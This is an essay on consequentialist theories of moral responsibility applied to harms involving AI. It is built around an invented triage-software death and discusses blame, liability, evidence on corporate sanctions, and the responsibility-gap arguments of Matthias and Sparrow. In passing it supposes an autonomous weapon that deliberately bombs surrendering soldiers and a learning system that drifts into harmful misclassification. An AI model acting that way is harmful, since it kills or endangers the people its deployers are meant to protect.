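# Consequentialist responsibility for what AI systems do, and how it changes when they help design themselves

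## What does a consequentialist mean by responsibility?

Consequentialism is the family of moral views on which acts, rules or practices are right or justified because of the value of their results. The best-known is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Utilitarians count only well-being, and they count everyone's equally. Most writing about consequentialism concerns what people ought to do, but it also applies to questions of responsibility, such as whom to blame when something goes wrong, who should pay for the damage, and who should prevent it from happening again. Artificial intelligence makes these questions harder because an AI system can play a part in someone's death even though nobody chose that death and many people were involved with the system.

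Suppose a firm (the developer) builds an AI triage system, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, and a hospital (the deployer) uses it in its emergency department. The system rates a patient's complaint as minor, the staff accept the rating and send the patient home, and the patient, who needed urgent treatment, dies. Two people can agree on every fact of this case and still give different answers about who was responsible, because they disagree about morality or because they mean different things by "responsible".

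### Judging by results

Consequentialists disagree about what to judge by its results. Hooker (2020), in *The role(s) of rules in consequentialist ethics*, sets out the two main positions. For a maximizing act-consequentialist, an act is permissible if no alternative open to the agent would have had better results. For a rule-consequentialist, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, and the best code is the one that would do the most good if people in general internalised it, so that it shaped their habits and motives as well as their beliefs. To judge the hospital's decision to deploy the triage system, an act-consequentialist compares it with the other decisions the hospital could have made. A rule-consequentialist works out which rules for buying and supervising medical software would do the most good across hospitals generally, then checks whether this hospital followed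 them. If the rules require a local trial and the hospital skipped it, the hospital did wrong on this view even if the trial would have found nothing.

Many act-consequentialists judge motives, institutions and practices by their results, just as they judge acts. This includes the practice of blaming people.

A consequentialist must also decide whether to count the results that actually followed or those it was reasonable to expect. The usual way to assess expected results is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In Hooker's example, an act has a 40% chance of a result worth +5 and a 60% chance of a result worth −3. Its expected value is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the only alternative is worth 0, the act is barely worth doing, even though it will probably turn out badly.

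*Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which an act's expected and actual results lead to different moral judgments. Alice meets a runaway teenager who wants to go home, and she buys the teenager a bus ticket. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted rightly if her act is judged by its expected results, but wrongly if it is judged by its actual results. Some utilitarians accept that she acted wrongly but call it blameless wrongdoing, because her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the crash.

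In the triage case, suppose that unaided staff would wrongly send home ten patients in every 10,000, and that good trial evidence indicates the number would be six with the system (the figures are invented). Deploying the system then has the higher expected value, other things equal. One death does not show that the deployment had bad actual results, because those results include the deaths that the system prevented. But if this hospital's patients turn out to differ from those in the trial, and the number is fourteen, then the hospital acted wrongly by the standard of actual results and rightly by the standard of expected results.

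Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and Hooker lists several possible sources: what the agent believes, what people around the agent believe, or what the available evidence supports. The encyclopedia entry illustrates a similar choice with a family that eats rotten meat. Bob makes his children ill because he doesn't notice the rot, though he would have if he had paid attention. Carol notices it and serves the meat anyway, hoping for the best. Their son Don feeds it to his sister without knowing enough to realise that rotten meat is dangerous. Only Carol did wrong if only foreseen results matter, but Bob did too if foreseeable results matter. Don's act is wrong only if the standard is how likely the harm was, regardless of what he could have known.

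Developers can be in any of these positions. One firm never looks for a fault that ordinary testing would have found, another finds the fault and ships the product anyway, and a third lacks the medical knowledge to recognise it as a fault. A standard that counts only foreseen results seems to favour the firm that tests least, which gives consequentialists a reason to count foreseeable results instead. A defender of the foreseen standard can reply that skipping the tests was itself an act, and that the firm may well have foreseen the risk of doing so.

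Hooker argues that people usually should not make everyday decisions by multiplying values by probabilities. They lack most of the numbers, and finding them can take more effort than a better choice would be worth. They also bias their estimates in their own favour, and nobody could trust a neighbour who would lie or steal whenever the calculation favoured it. Nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend living by fairly ordinary moral rules. They still judge whether an act was right by its results, so a person can follow the best available procedure and still do the wrong thing. Investors do something similar when they buy an index fund instead of estimating each stock's return, even though total return is what makes an investment good.

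### Five senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone aboard. He was also rumoured to be insane, which raises the question of whether he was responsible for anything he did. Hart distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI systems, treating moral responsibility as a separate sense and taking capacity for granted in human beings. Together, the two lists give five senses of responsibility.

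| Sense | Meaning | An instance from the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of the outcome | The software's rating, the decision to follow it and the illness itself all contributed to the death |
| Task responsibility | A forward-looking duty to see to it that something happens, or to prevent it | A senior nurse may have the duty of reviewing low ratings |
| Blameworthiness | Being someone whom it is appropriate to blame | A manager at the firm may have concealed a known fault |
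| Liability | A duty to compensate for harm | The hospital may owe the family money |
| Capacity | Being the kind of agent whom others can hold responsible at all | The nurse and the manager qualify; a thermometer does not |

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A storm or a piece of software can be a cause in this sense. In the triage case, the people who chose the training data and the official who approved the purchase probably are too. In Porter and colleagues' framework, a person must be causally responsible for a harm to be morally responsible for it, but being a cause is not nearly enough. People easily forget this. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because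 readers take it as an accusation.

Task responsibility concerns future duties, and a person can have it without having done anything wrong. If the firm hires a safety engineer the week after the death, she may immediately have a duty to prevent another, though nobody could sensibly blame her for the first. Porter and colleagues add that, to be assigned fairly, such a duty should be clear, suit the context, be within the person's ability, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a duty that fails these conditions is expecting a human driver to take over an automated car instantly.

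Someone can also be liable without being blameworthy. In many legal systems an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was not careless.

Capacity consists of abilities such as understanding, reasoning and self-control. Porter and colleagues assume that present AI systems are not moral agents, because the systems cannot choose to act differently. On this view, engineers can give a triage system a job, but the system cannot owe patients anything, and anyone investigating blame has to look beyond the software to the people and institutions around it. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for different reasons, such as the systems' lack of consciousness or understanding.

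Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes more concepts, six in all, and attributes several common disputes about responsibility to people switching between them. This is easy to do in the triage case, where "the hospital is responsible" could mean that its staff sent the patient home, that it must compensate the family, or that its managers behaved badly. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

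### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually attach two conditions to blameworthiness. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered to the outcome and was not, for instance, under duress. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what the act might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions because it separates freedom to act from causal influence over events, but both concern what was up to the person, and most writers treat them together as control.

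The same entry describes a case in which the knowledge condition is hard to apply. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients over two years in the 1980s, and the overdoses contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that she had become used to the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She ignored them and did not notice when the machine was about to deliver an overdose. In one sense she had the information, because the warning was in front of her. But she had learned from experience that such messages meant little, and whether she could reasonably have known better depends on what the manufacturer and her employer had told her.

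Ignorance excuses only when it was reasonable. This makes the knowledge condition stricter for developers than it first appears, because they can often find out more by testing. Some philosophers still think that a system's autonomy can mean nobody meets both the knowledge and control conditions, and they call the result a responsibility gap. A consequentialist must first explain why control and knowledge should matter at all if results are what justify blame. The main attempts to explain this are moral influence theories, which justify holding people responsible by the effects of doing so on how they and others think and act.

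### Wrong acts, useful blame and the next patient

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick gave the word "responsible" a utilitarian meaning. To call a man responsible for a harmful act is to hold that it is right to punish him for it, mainly so that fear of punishment will stop him and others from doing similar things again. Sidgwick pointed out that even someone who thinks every act is the necessary effect of earlier causes can use the word this way. The definition requires only that punishing the man do some good, even if he was not free of those causes.

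Punishing, praising and blaming are acts, so a consequentialist judges them by their results, some of which are bad. Sidgwick counted the pain of remorse and of other people's disapproval among things to be avoided for their own sake. A utilitarian morality that works through penalties is therefore "self-limiting", in that it does not extend to areas of conduct where the gain from condemning people is small or doubtful. It may still make sense to praise those who do better than average in these areas. Sidgwick also thought it consistent to admire someone's motive or character, as the kind it is useful to encourage, while disapproving of what it led to on a particular occasion.

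It follows that a wrong act does not always warrant blame. An engineer at the triage firm might make a careless change to the software, discover the mistake and report it at once. The change was wrong. Publicly condemning her might make her colleagues more careful, but it might also teach them to hide their own mistakes, and patients would be worse off if the second effect were larger. The firm has good reason to praise her for reporting the mistake promptly.

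A consequentialist who takes this view has to separate three questions: whether the act was wrong, whether blaming the agent would do good, and who should have the task of preventing a repeat. Mill partly merged the first two. In his view, an act is wrong only if it fails to produce the most good and the agent is liable to punishment for the failure, so an act may not be wrong if punishing the agent would be a mistake. Most later consequentialists have preferred to let the answers differ.

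Hooker thinks act-consequentialists have let blameworthiness and wrongness diverge too far. They usually say that people should blame an agent if and only if doing so will maximise the good. Suppose an employee who left work early admits it when asked, because honesty is one of the rules that consequentialists want people to live by. The admission only annoys the boss, so it was wrong by the act-consequentialist standard. The theory would recommend blaming the employee if that were useful, even though the employee followed the theory's advice. It could even recommend blaming someone whose act was right. Hooker grants that this involves no contradiction but finds it extremely counterintuitive. He would tie blameworthiness to wrongness, so that only wrong acts are blameworthy, and a wrong act is blameworthy unless the agent has an excuse. A man who throws a punch after someone has secretly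 drugged him has such an excuse.

The objection is strongest against blaming people who did nothing wrong. It does not defeat Sidgwick's point about restraint, which concerns withholding blame from wrongdoers. An engineer can be blameworthy, in Hooker's sense, even when everyone around her has good reason not to express blame.

Prevention needs separate treatment because the person best able to prevent the next death may have had nothing to do with the last one. Hospitals using AI already have reason to worry about confusing the questions. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians who serve as the final safeguard on an AI tool's advice, after many design and purchasing decisions. A clinician who follows a bad recommendation risks bearing all the liability, partly because the person nearest to the harm is the easiest to sue. But she may be poorly placed to prevent a repeat, since she cannot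 retrain the software and has probably never seen its test results.

In the case of the triage death, we need different evidence to answer each question. To judge whether the firm was wrong to release the system as it stood, or the hospital was wrong to rely on it as it did, we need to know what alternatives each had and what each could have foreseen. Whether blaming the firm, the hospital or the staff would do good depends on who would change their conduct in response, and on whether they would become more careful or only more guarded. To decide who should have the task of preventing the next such death, we need to know who can detect the system's errors, who can correct them, and how much patients would lose if that person did this task instead of another.

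### The rivals: desert and relationships

Philosophers who base responsibility on desert would put the second question differently, because they hold that a wrongdoer deserves blame for what he did and for his state of mind when he did it. Sidgwick described the ordinary idea of retributive justice as concerned only with the past, not with the effects of reward or punishment. He thought that strict retribution, with no regard for prevention, made punishment "a purely useless evil". He also thought that nobody could run a system of punishment on it, so the theoretical disagreement would rarely make a practical difference. It could make one in the triage case if a manager at the firm knowingly hid a fault and has since retired, and nobody else would learn anything from the affair. A consequentialist may then find little reason to blame him, while a desert theorist will say that he still deserves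 blame.

Relationship-based accounts start from what people expect of one another. They usually draw on P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*. *Freedom and Resentment* treats resentment and gratitude as responses to the good or ill will that other people show. Strawson argued that defending blame by its usefulness in regulating behaviour leaves out something essential to it. Porter and colleagues draw on this tradition in making moral accountability depend on a failure to meet a standard of care and respect for others. On such an account, the patient's family may rightly resent a firm that released a system it knew to be faulty, whether or not their resentment makes the next release safer.

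## When is blame justified, if only its effects can justify it?

Sidgwick tied responsibility to the usefulness of punishment, and the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart turned this idea into a theory of who can be responsible. In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), Smart compared two boys who neglect their homework. Tommy is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments make no difference to what he does. The other boy is lazy, and a threatening schoolmaster can get him to work. The lazy boy's conduct may be solely the outcome of his environment, but the schoolmaster is part of that environment, so holding him responsible serves a purpose that holding Tommy responsible does not. Smart concluded that a responsible agent is one whom praise and blame can influence.

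Smart liked this test partly because it avoids a dispute about free will. Libertarians about free will think that people are responsible only if earlier causes do not settle what they choose. Smart thought that this kind of freedom made no sense. Someone whose actions happened by pure chance would hardly be free. Smart (1984) later pointed out in *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* that such a person might find himself, to his horror, eating a toad.

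In the same book he described two men threatened with death. One is carrying a charity's money and gives it to a robber. The other is a secret agent who gives an enemy the names of his colleagues, who will then be killed. Each man does what he most wants to do in the circumstances, and each would have acted differently if he had wanted to, so Smart counted them as equally free. But censuring the agent may encourage other agents to stay silent. Censuring the first man would do no good, because it is better for the charity to lose its money than for him to lose his life. Smart thought this difference explained why people hold only the agent responsible.

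The same reasoning applies to harm that nobody intended. A man who runs down a crowded street to catch up with a friend, and injures a child, is reckless if he knew the risk and negligent if he should have thought of it but didn't. Holding such people responsible encourages others to think before they act. Smart adopted the philosopher Frank Jackson's view that such people do wrong by failing to maximise expected moral utility. For a utilitarian, expected moral utility is expected value, calculated from the person's own probabilities. If the man had been chasing a terrorist whom he was likely to catch, he would not have been blameworthy, even if the terrorist escaped and the child was hurt. Stopping to consider the probabilities is also an act with an expected value, so this account can also blame a developer that never looked for faults.

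Smart also suggested that the test of diminished responsibility could be whether a person can be influenced. Threats do not stop a kleptomaniac from stealing, and punishing one kleptomaniac does not deter the others. But he noted that if sane offenders can fool court psychiatrists, leniency towards the mentally ill weakens deterrence for everyone. The effects of granting an excuse therefore depend partly on who else will claim it, which matters a good deal when companies can use lawyers to claim it.

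### From better behaviour to better judgment

In *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, Jefferson (2019) defends a revised version of Smart's theory and compares it with several others. Smart wanted blame to change behaviour. In their revised theories, Jefferson, Richard Arneson, Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer think blame should also develop moral agency, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. For instance, a developer with this ability would notice that patients cannot check triage software for themselves, and would treat that as a reason to test it more thoroughly.

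McGeer, partly in work with Philip Pettit, has explained how blame could have this effect. People know that others will judge what they do, so they imagine these reactions beforehand and think about how they would justify themselves. This draws their attention to reasons they might otherwise have ignored. A product manager who expects to have to explain a release decision to a patient's family will probably think harder about the patient. On this account, blame can improve a decision even if it is never expressed, as long as the decision-maker expects it.

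The revised theories also allow anger and resentment. Smart wanted people to give up any emotion that depended on a belief in libertarian free will. Arneson, in *The Smart theory of moral responsibility and desert* (2003), held that the effects of these emotions might justify keeping them even if Smart was right that they involve a mistake. Jefferson doubts that they must involve a mistake. She thinks guilt and resentment make wrongdoing less attractive, which is a good reason to keep them if the aim is to develop moral agency.

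For Smart, a particular act of blame is justified if it improves the conduct of the person blamed. Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), instead justifies the whole practice of holding one another responsible by its effects. If the practice tends, over time and on balance, to make people more responsive to moral considerations, then an expression of indignation can be appropriate even when it influences nobody, because it helps keep the practice going.

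The value of the practice does not by itself determine who is a responsible agent. Vargas holds that an agent is responsible if she can detect the relevant moral considerations and govern herself by them. If she failed to do so on some occasion, she still counts as able to if she would have succeeded in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations. What counts as "suitable" and "similar" depends on which standard would best cultivate moral agency. Critics object that this makes the test redundant, because we can't set the standard without already knowing what kinds of people it is useful to blame.

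Jefferson defines responsible agents as those who can develop and maintain moral agency through being held responsible by others. Someone who could never learn from this is exempt. If psychopaths cannot understand moral demands, which she regards as an open question, other people may restrain or deter them but should not expect them to acknowledge that they did wrong. She thinks responsibility comes in degrees. A child who kicks a playmate is partly responsible, and her parents rightly explain more and punish less than they would with an adult. The degree depends on how well the person can understand moral reasons and act on them. It cannot simply match how easily blame influences someone, because children would then be more responsible than adults.

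### Three firms

Suppose three firms have each sold hospitals a triage system with a fault that ordinary testing would have found. The first is careless, but would start testing properly if hospitals and newspapers criticised it. The second has gone bankrupt and dismissed its staff, so it has nothing left to reform. The third would respond to criticism by shutting out independent researchers and telling its engineers to stop recording faults. The philosophers above write about people, and others dispute whether a company can itself be a moral agent. This example assumes only that a company's managers can respond to moral reasons and change how it works.

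All of these accounts support blaming the careless firm, but they differ on the bankrupt one. The bankrupt firm fails Smart's test, because nothing anyone says can affect what it does. Jefferson discusses a similar problem about the dead. She thinks we can truly say that a dead man acted badly and was blameworthy while he lived, but not that he is blameworthy now. Condemning him may still do some good, because living people care about their posthumous reputations. The same could be said of the bankrupt firm, except that criticism can still reach its former managers, who are probably alive and may be working for another developer. Vargas would ask whether the managers could have recognised the need for testing when they released the system, and the later bankruptcy doesn't affect the answer.

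The secretive firm is a bigger problem for Smart's view. If blame is justified only when it improves the conduct of whoever receives it, then nobody should blame this firm, because it would react so badly. Other firms could learn to avoid blame in the same way.

Blaming only the firms that would reform can save fewer lives than blaming every careless firm, because firms can learn how to escape blame. Suppose there are ten careless firms. If critics blame all of them, eight will reform, each preventing five deaths, and two will become secretive, each causing four extra deaths. This saves 8 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 32 lives. Blaming only the eight that would reform saves 40. But if two of those eight realise that critics spare firms with a reputation for secrecy, and acquire that reputation themselves, critics will blame only six firms and save 6 × 5 = 30 lives, two fewer than by blaming all ten.

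An act-consequentialist can take this into account, because sparing the secretive firm encourages others to hide their faults, but in practice this effect is easy to overlook. A journalist deciding whether to publish a critical article can see that the firm will stop recording faults, but cannot easily see what a hundred other firms will conclude if she says nothing. If she decides each case by the effects she can see, she may stay silent too often. Smart may have had general tendencies in mind. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, he held that people allocate responsibility where rewards and punishments "have tended to work".

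Judging the practice of blame as a whole creates a different problem. A critic may sometimes have good reason to think that blaming a particular firm will do more harm than good, even after allowing for the effect on other firms. Vargas and Jefferson can still call the firm blameworthy, but a critic who cares about results will want to know why she should speak up. Jefferson can reply that the critic need not, because a firm can be blameworthy even when it makes no sense for a particular person to blame it. The secretive firm may not respect newspapers but may listen to the hospitals that buy its software, in which case the hospitals should do the criticising. If nobody's criticism could ever improve its managers' judgment, they are not responsible agents on Jefferson's account, and regulators would have to manage them with inspections and penalties.

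McGeer and Pettit's mechanism also has a weakness here. The secretive firm is very sensitive to what other people think, but it prepares for blame by concealing faults instead of fixing them.

### Is influence the right reason to blame?

Strawson objected that usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. If someone told the dead patient's family that their resentment of the firm was justified because it would improve the next release, the family would feel misunderstood.

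Jefferson replies that evaluating an act differs from deciding how to respond to it. We look at what the firm did and why to find out whether it acted with ill will or indifference, but the appropriate response depends on the effects on people's relationships and moral agency. The family need not think about these effects, and it may be better if they don't. Jefferson compares this with Peter Railton's argument that a consequentialist may get better results by not always aiming at them. People who calculated the benefits of every expression of anger or gratitude would probably have worse relationships.

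McGeer also points out that Strawson gave effects some importance. He accepted that people may have good reason to change or drop a practice if they discover that it does not regulate behaviour as they believed. She even interprets him as an indirect consequentialist, though this is controversial. Others think his main point was that people cannot give up attitudes such as resentment, whatever their effects.

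Jefferson's reply explains why a consequentialist need not ask the family to justify their feelings by results. But Jefferson thinks that if resentment turned out to do no good at all, people should abandon it as far as they can. Many of Strawson's followers would say that the firm's indifference still made the resentment appropriate. This disagreement may not matter much to a regulator deciding what to do about the firm, but it does matter if we want to know whether the family are right to be angry.

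A related objection is that moral influence theory treats blame as a kind of animal training. A dog owner also uses rewards and punishments to change behaviour, yet nobody thinks this makes the dog morally responsible. The difference is hard to explain on Smart's theory. On the revised theories, blame is supposed to improve the blamed agent's understanding of moral reasons, whereas a dog owner does not expect the dog to understand why stealing food is wrong. This also rules out blaming an AI system that cannot understand moral reasons, even if training can change its behaviour.

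This works only if blame improves moral understanding. Dane Leigh Gogoshin argues in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) that people can respond to these practices without being sensitive to moral reasons. An engineer who fears criticism may learn to write safety documents that satisfy reviewers without asking whether patients are safe. Social pressure can also teach bad norms as effectively as good ones. Some people seem to need less social feedback than McGeer's account suggests. Autistic people often find such feedback hard to interpret, but as a group they are no more likely than others to behave immorally or criminally. Blame may still teach people something about morality, but these problems make better behaviour weak evidence of better understanding.

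### Useful scapegoats

Hooker's worry about blaming people who did nothing wrong resembles an older objection, that consequentialism would permit punishing the innocent if this did enough good. Suppose the nurse who accepted the triage system's rating did what her employer had trained her to do. Patients are now afraid to come to the hospital, and its managers think publicly blaming her would reassure those patients. If some of them need urgent treatment, blaming her might save lives.

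Smart could say that a person is not responsible just because blaming them would benefit others. But as a utilitarian, he would still have had to consider blaming them.

Jefferson distinguishes blaming the innocent, who have done nothing wrong, from blaming the non-responsible, who cannot learn from it. Her theory is more exposed to the second problem. It counts the effects of blame on everyone who takes part in the practice, so it might seem to justify blaming Tommy for his homework in order to make his classmates work harder. She considers four ways to respond:

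- accept that blaming him is justified if it benefits others enough;
- stop counting the effects on other people;
- require that only responsible agents be blamed, whatever the benefits of blaming anyone else;
- deny that blaming the non-responsible improves anybody's moral agency.

She adopts the last two. Her example is severely autistic, non-verbal teenagers who attack their families when under stress. Their families may need to restrain them, but treating them as fully blameworthy would teach nobody anything about morality. It would only show a lack of compassion and a poor understanding of what moral agency requires. She also says that people have a right not to be blamed when they are not blameworthy, which gives the innocent further protection. She can say this because she is committed to consequentialism only about how to respond to wrongdoing, not about what makes acts right or wrong.

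Someone who is a consequentialist about everything cannot treat this right as basic, but can defend a rule against scapegoating by its results. If hospital managers may blame whichever employee is most convenient, careful work no longer protects anyone, so staff have less reason to be careful. The fault also stays in the software and may kill another patient. These effects are probably enough to condemn most real scapegoating, including the hospital's. They are less convincing in an imaginary case where the managers know that nobody will find out and that the fault has already been fixed, and an act-consequentialist might have to accept blaming the nurse there. A rule-consequentialist has a better reply, because they judge a code by what would happen if people generally accepted it, and people who accepted a code that allowed secret scapegoating would know that any official blame might be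 false.

Consequentialists could avoid Jefferson's problem by ignoring effects on other people, but they would then lose the main reason for condemning the bankrupt firm and much of the reason for penalising the others.

### Does blame change what firms do?

The best evidence about firms concerns official penalties and publicity. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied press releases the US workplace safety regulator issued about employers who had broken safety rules. The regulator used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, so Johnson could compare cases just above and just below it. He found that publicising one workplace's violations led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. By his estimate, the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. This is good evidence that public criticism can influence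 firms, but it does not show why. Managers may have felt ashamed or worried about losing workers and customers.

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) studied pollution by American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. This last finding is in some tension with Johnson's result, though the two studies looked at different industries and kinds of sanction.

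In *What Works?* (2016), a wider review of research on corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found that punitive sanctions alone had no clear deterrent effect, but that combinations of measures worked better. So the evidence does not show that punishing firms generally makes them behave well, although fines and publicity have worked in particular settings.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to AI developers. An inspector can see that a machine has no safety guard or measure what a mill puts into a river, but a fault in a triage system may be visible only in data the developer holds, which makes it easier to conceal. Blame may also reduce reporting. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital teams with better leadership reported more medication errors, and suggested that their members were more willing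 to admit mistakes. Her study covered only a few teams and could not establish cause and effect, but it shows why a fall in reported faults need not mean a product has become safer.

This research supports Smart's original theory more than it supports the revised versions. Fines and bad publicity can change firms' behaviour, at least when somebody can check it. None of these studies measured whether managers became better at recognising moral reasons, and the revised theories depend on blame having that effect.

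### Is the practice worth protecting?

Philosophers who write about AI often assume that moral responsibility is vital to society, and that society will lose something important if AI systems cause harms for which nobody is to blame. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that such responsibility gaps exist but rejects the assumption, arguing that the practice of holding people responsible was already fundamentally flawed and that AI does not threaten the goods that matter in it.

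To identify these goods, Gogoshin surveys what philosophers have thought blame is for. Daniel Dennett emphasises deterrence, arguing that most people are rational enough to avoid wrongdoing when it has unpleasant consequences, and that they gain the benefits of cooperation in return. For Miranda Fricker, the point of blame is to inspire remorse, so that the wrongdoer comes to see the act as the victim does. T. M. Scanlon thinks blame adjusts a relationship that the wrongdoer has damaged. Others see it as a protest, or as a way for people to work out what they owe one another when circumstances change. Gogoshin finds two main aims behind these accounts, cultivating responsible behaviour, which reduces harm, and getting people to take responsibility.

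Neither aim obviously depends on desert, and Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame anyway. Gogoshin does not think that punishing wrongdoers is good in itself, but takes seriously the thought that someone who causes grave harm out of malice cannot simply "get away with it". Gogoshin thinks justice can take forms other than retribution, some of which need not involve punishment. Gogoshin also thinks that the people and agendas behind AI systems matter more than how opaque and hard to control the systems are.

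A consequentialist can agree with much of this. If blame does more harm than good, people should replace it with something better, such as open investigations, inspections or compensation that does not depend on blame. Jefferson also says people should abandon blaming practices that fail to develop moral agency, and she cites Hanna Pickard's work on how irrational and unhelpful blame can be.

So the disagreement is largely about what blame does and whether the alternatives would work better. Gogoshin cites research on the harms of blame, including work by Pickard. Some of it concerns people with addictions, for whom shame can make recovery harder. That is a good reason to be gentler with them, but it is little evidence of how blame affects a profitable company that skipped tests to save money. The finding may be more relevant to the company's engineers, especially if managers respond to public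 criticism by choosing one of them to take the blame.

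## Does a machine's autonomy excuse the people who built it?

Gogoshin thinks society can tolerate responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody is to blame for a harm because an autonomous system produced it. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, while others think they are serious enough to rule out using some systems. The dispute matters in the triage case because the firm's managers might say that they never chose to send the patient home and could not have known that the software would make a mistake about this patient.

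### How a gap could arise

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with the example of a candle. A man who burns down his house with one is responsible, because he knew what candles do and decided to light it, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases people hold responsible whoever could foresee and control what the object did.

Matthias argued that this doesn't work for machines that learn. Some office towers have elevators whose software learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It has to keep learning while in use because the traffic changes, for instance during a week-long conference on the 34th floor. Suppose an elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it cannot predict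 what the software will do on a particular afternoon, and occasional errors are part of how it learns. A programmer can find and correct a faulty instruction in a traditional program, but Matthias wrote that people can only test a neural network's behaviour from outside, and that even those tests soon go out of date if the network is still learning.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom we should try for it. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can control or predict what it does. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering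 artillery fire, but if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, we would be punishing him for a choice he did not make. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer.

The argument has three premises:

1. People are blameworthy for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous system does something harmful, nobody who built or used it had enough control or foresight.
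3. The system is not the kind of thing that anyone can justly blame.

It follows that nobody is blameworthy. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Both made exceptions. Sparrow allowed that designers are responsible if they were negligent. Matthias wrote in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers, but he called this "a different point".

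### The decision to release

A consequentialist looks mainly at the decision to release the triage system. People at the firm made that decision, and they could have tested the system for longer, restricted its use or abandoned it. We can judge their decision by its expected results, including whatever the system is likely to do afterwards.

This answer doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular error. A drug company can't tell which patient will have a fatal reaction, but if it knows that the drug kills one patient in 10,000, it can work out whether selling the drug will do more good than harm. Matthias dismissed statistics because they don't guarantee against errors. Even if we know that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, he wrote, an error can still happen, and we can't use that figure to determine who is responsible for it. He was right that the figure doesn't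 identify a culprit for the executive's missed meeting, but we can use it to help judge whether the manufacturer should have sold the elevator.

On this view, the system's autonomy matters only because it changes the probabilities. Suppose the triage system will keep learning from hospital records after its release (the figures are invented). There is a 90% chance that it will learn nothing harmful, in which case its errors will kill two patients. There is a 10% chance that it will learn to treat a dangerous complaint as minor, in which case its errors will kill 82. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 1.8 + 8.2 = 10. Nobody at the firm can say which will happen, but they know enough to see that the system is dangerous.

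Often a firm will not have such exact probabilities, but its engineers' ignorance excuses them only if it is reasonable. If they have no idea how likely the harmful outcome is, they usually have reason to find out, to start with a few hospitals, or to stop the system from learning after release.

### Jim, George and what other people do

Sparrow's comparison with grown-up children suggests that a person isn't responsible for what another agent later freely chooses to do. Consequentialists reject this even when the later agent is human. If I can predict that someone will do harm because of what I do, that harm is one of the results of my act.

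The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this committed consequentialists to a doctrine of negative responsibility, on which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves. He attacked this doctrine in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Smart, using two examples. In the first, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. In the second, George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly.

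A utilitarian will probably tell Jim to shoot and George to take the job. On this view, if Jim refuses, he is responsible for twenty deaths, and it makes no difference that Pedro fires the gun.

The same reasoning makes the triage firm responsible for more than what its software does. If the firm can predict that tired nurses will accept low ratings without checking them, it has to count the resulting deaths when it decides whether to release the system. It also has to count the deaths that would result from holding the system back.

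Williams objected that this ignores whose act it is. He agreed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, but thought George should refuse. George has built his life around certain convictions, and Williams found it absurd to expect him to set them aside because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. He called this demand "an attack on his integrity". He also thought anyone in Jim's position must take seriously the difference between killing someone and acting in a way that leads someone else to kill them. He based this difference mainly on whose projects the killing belongs to, and less on the distinction between acting and doing nothing.

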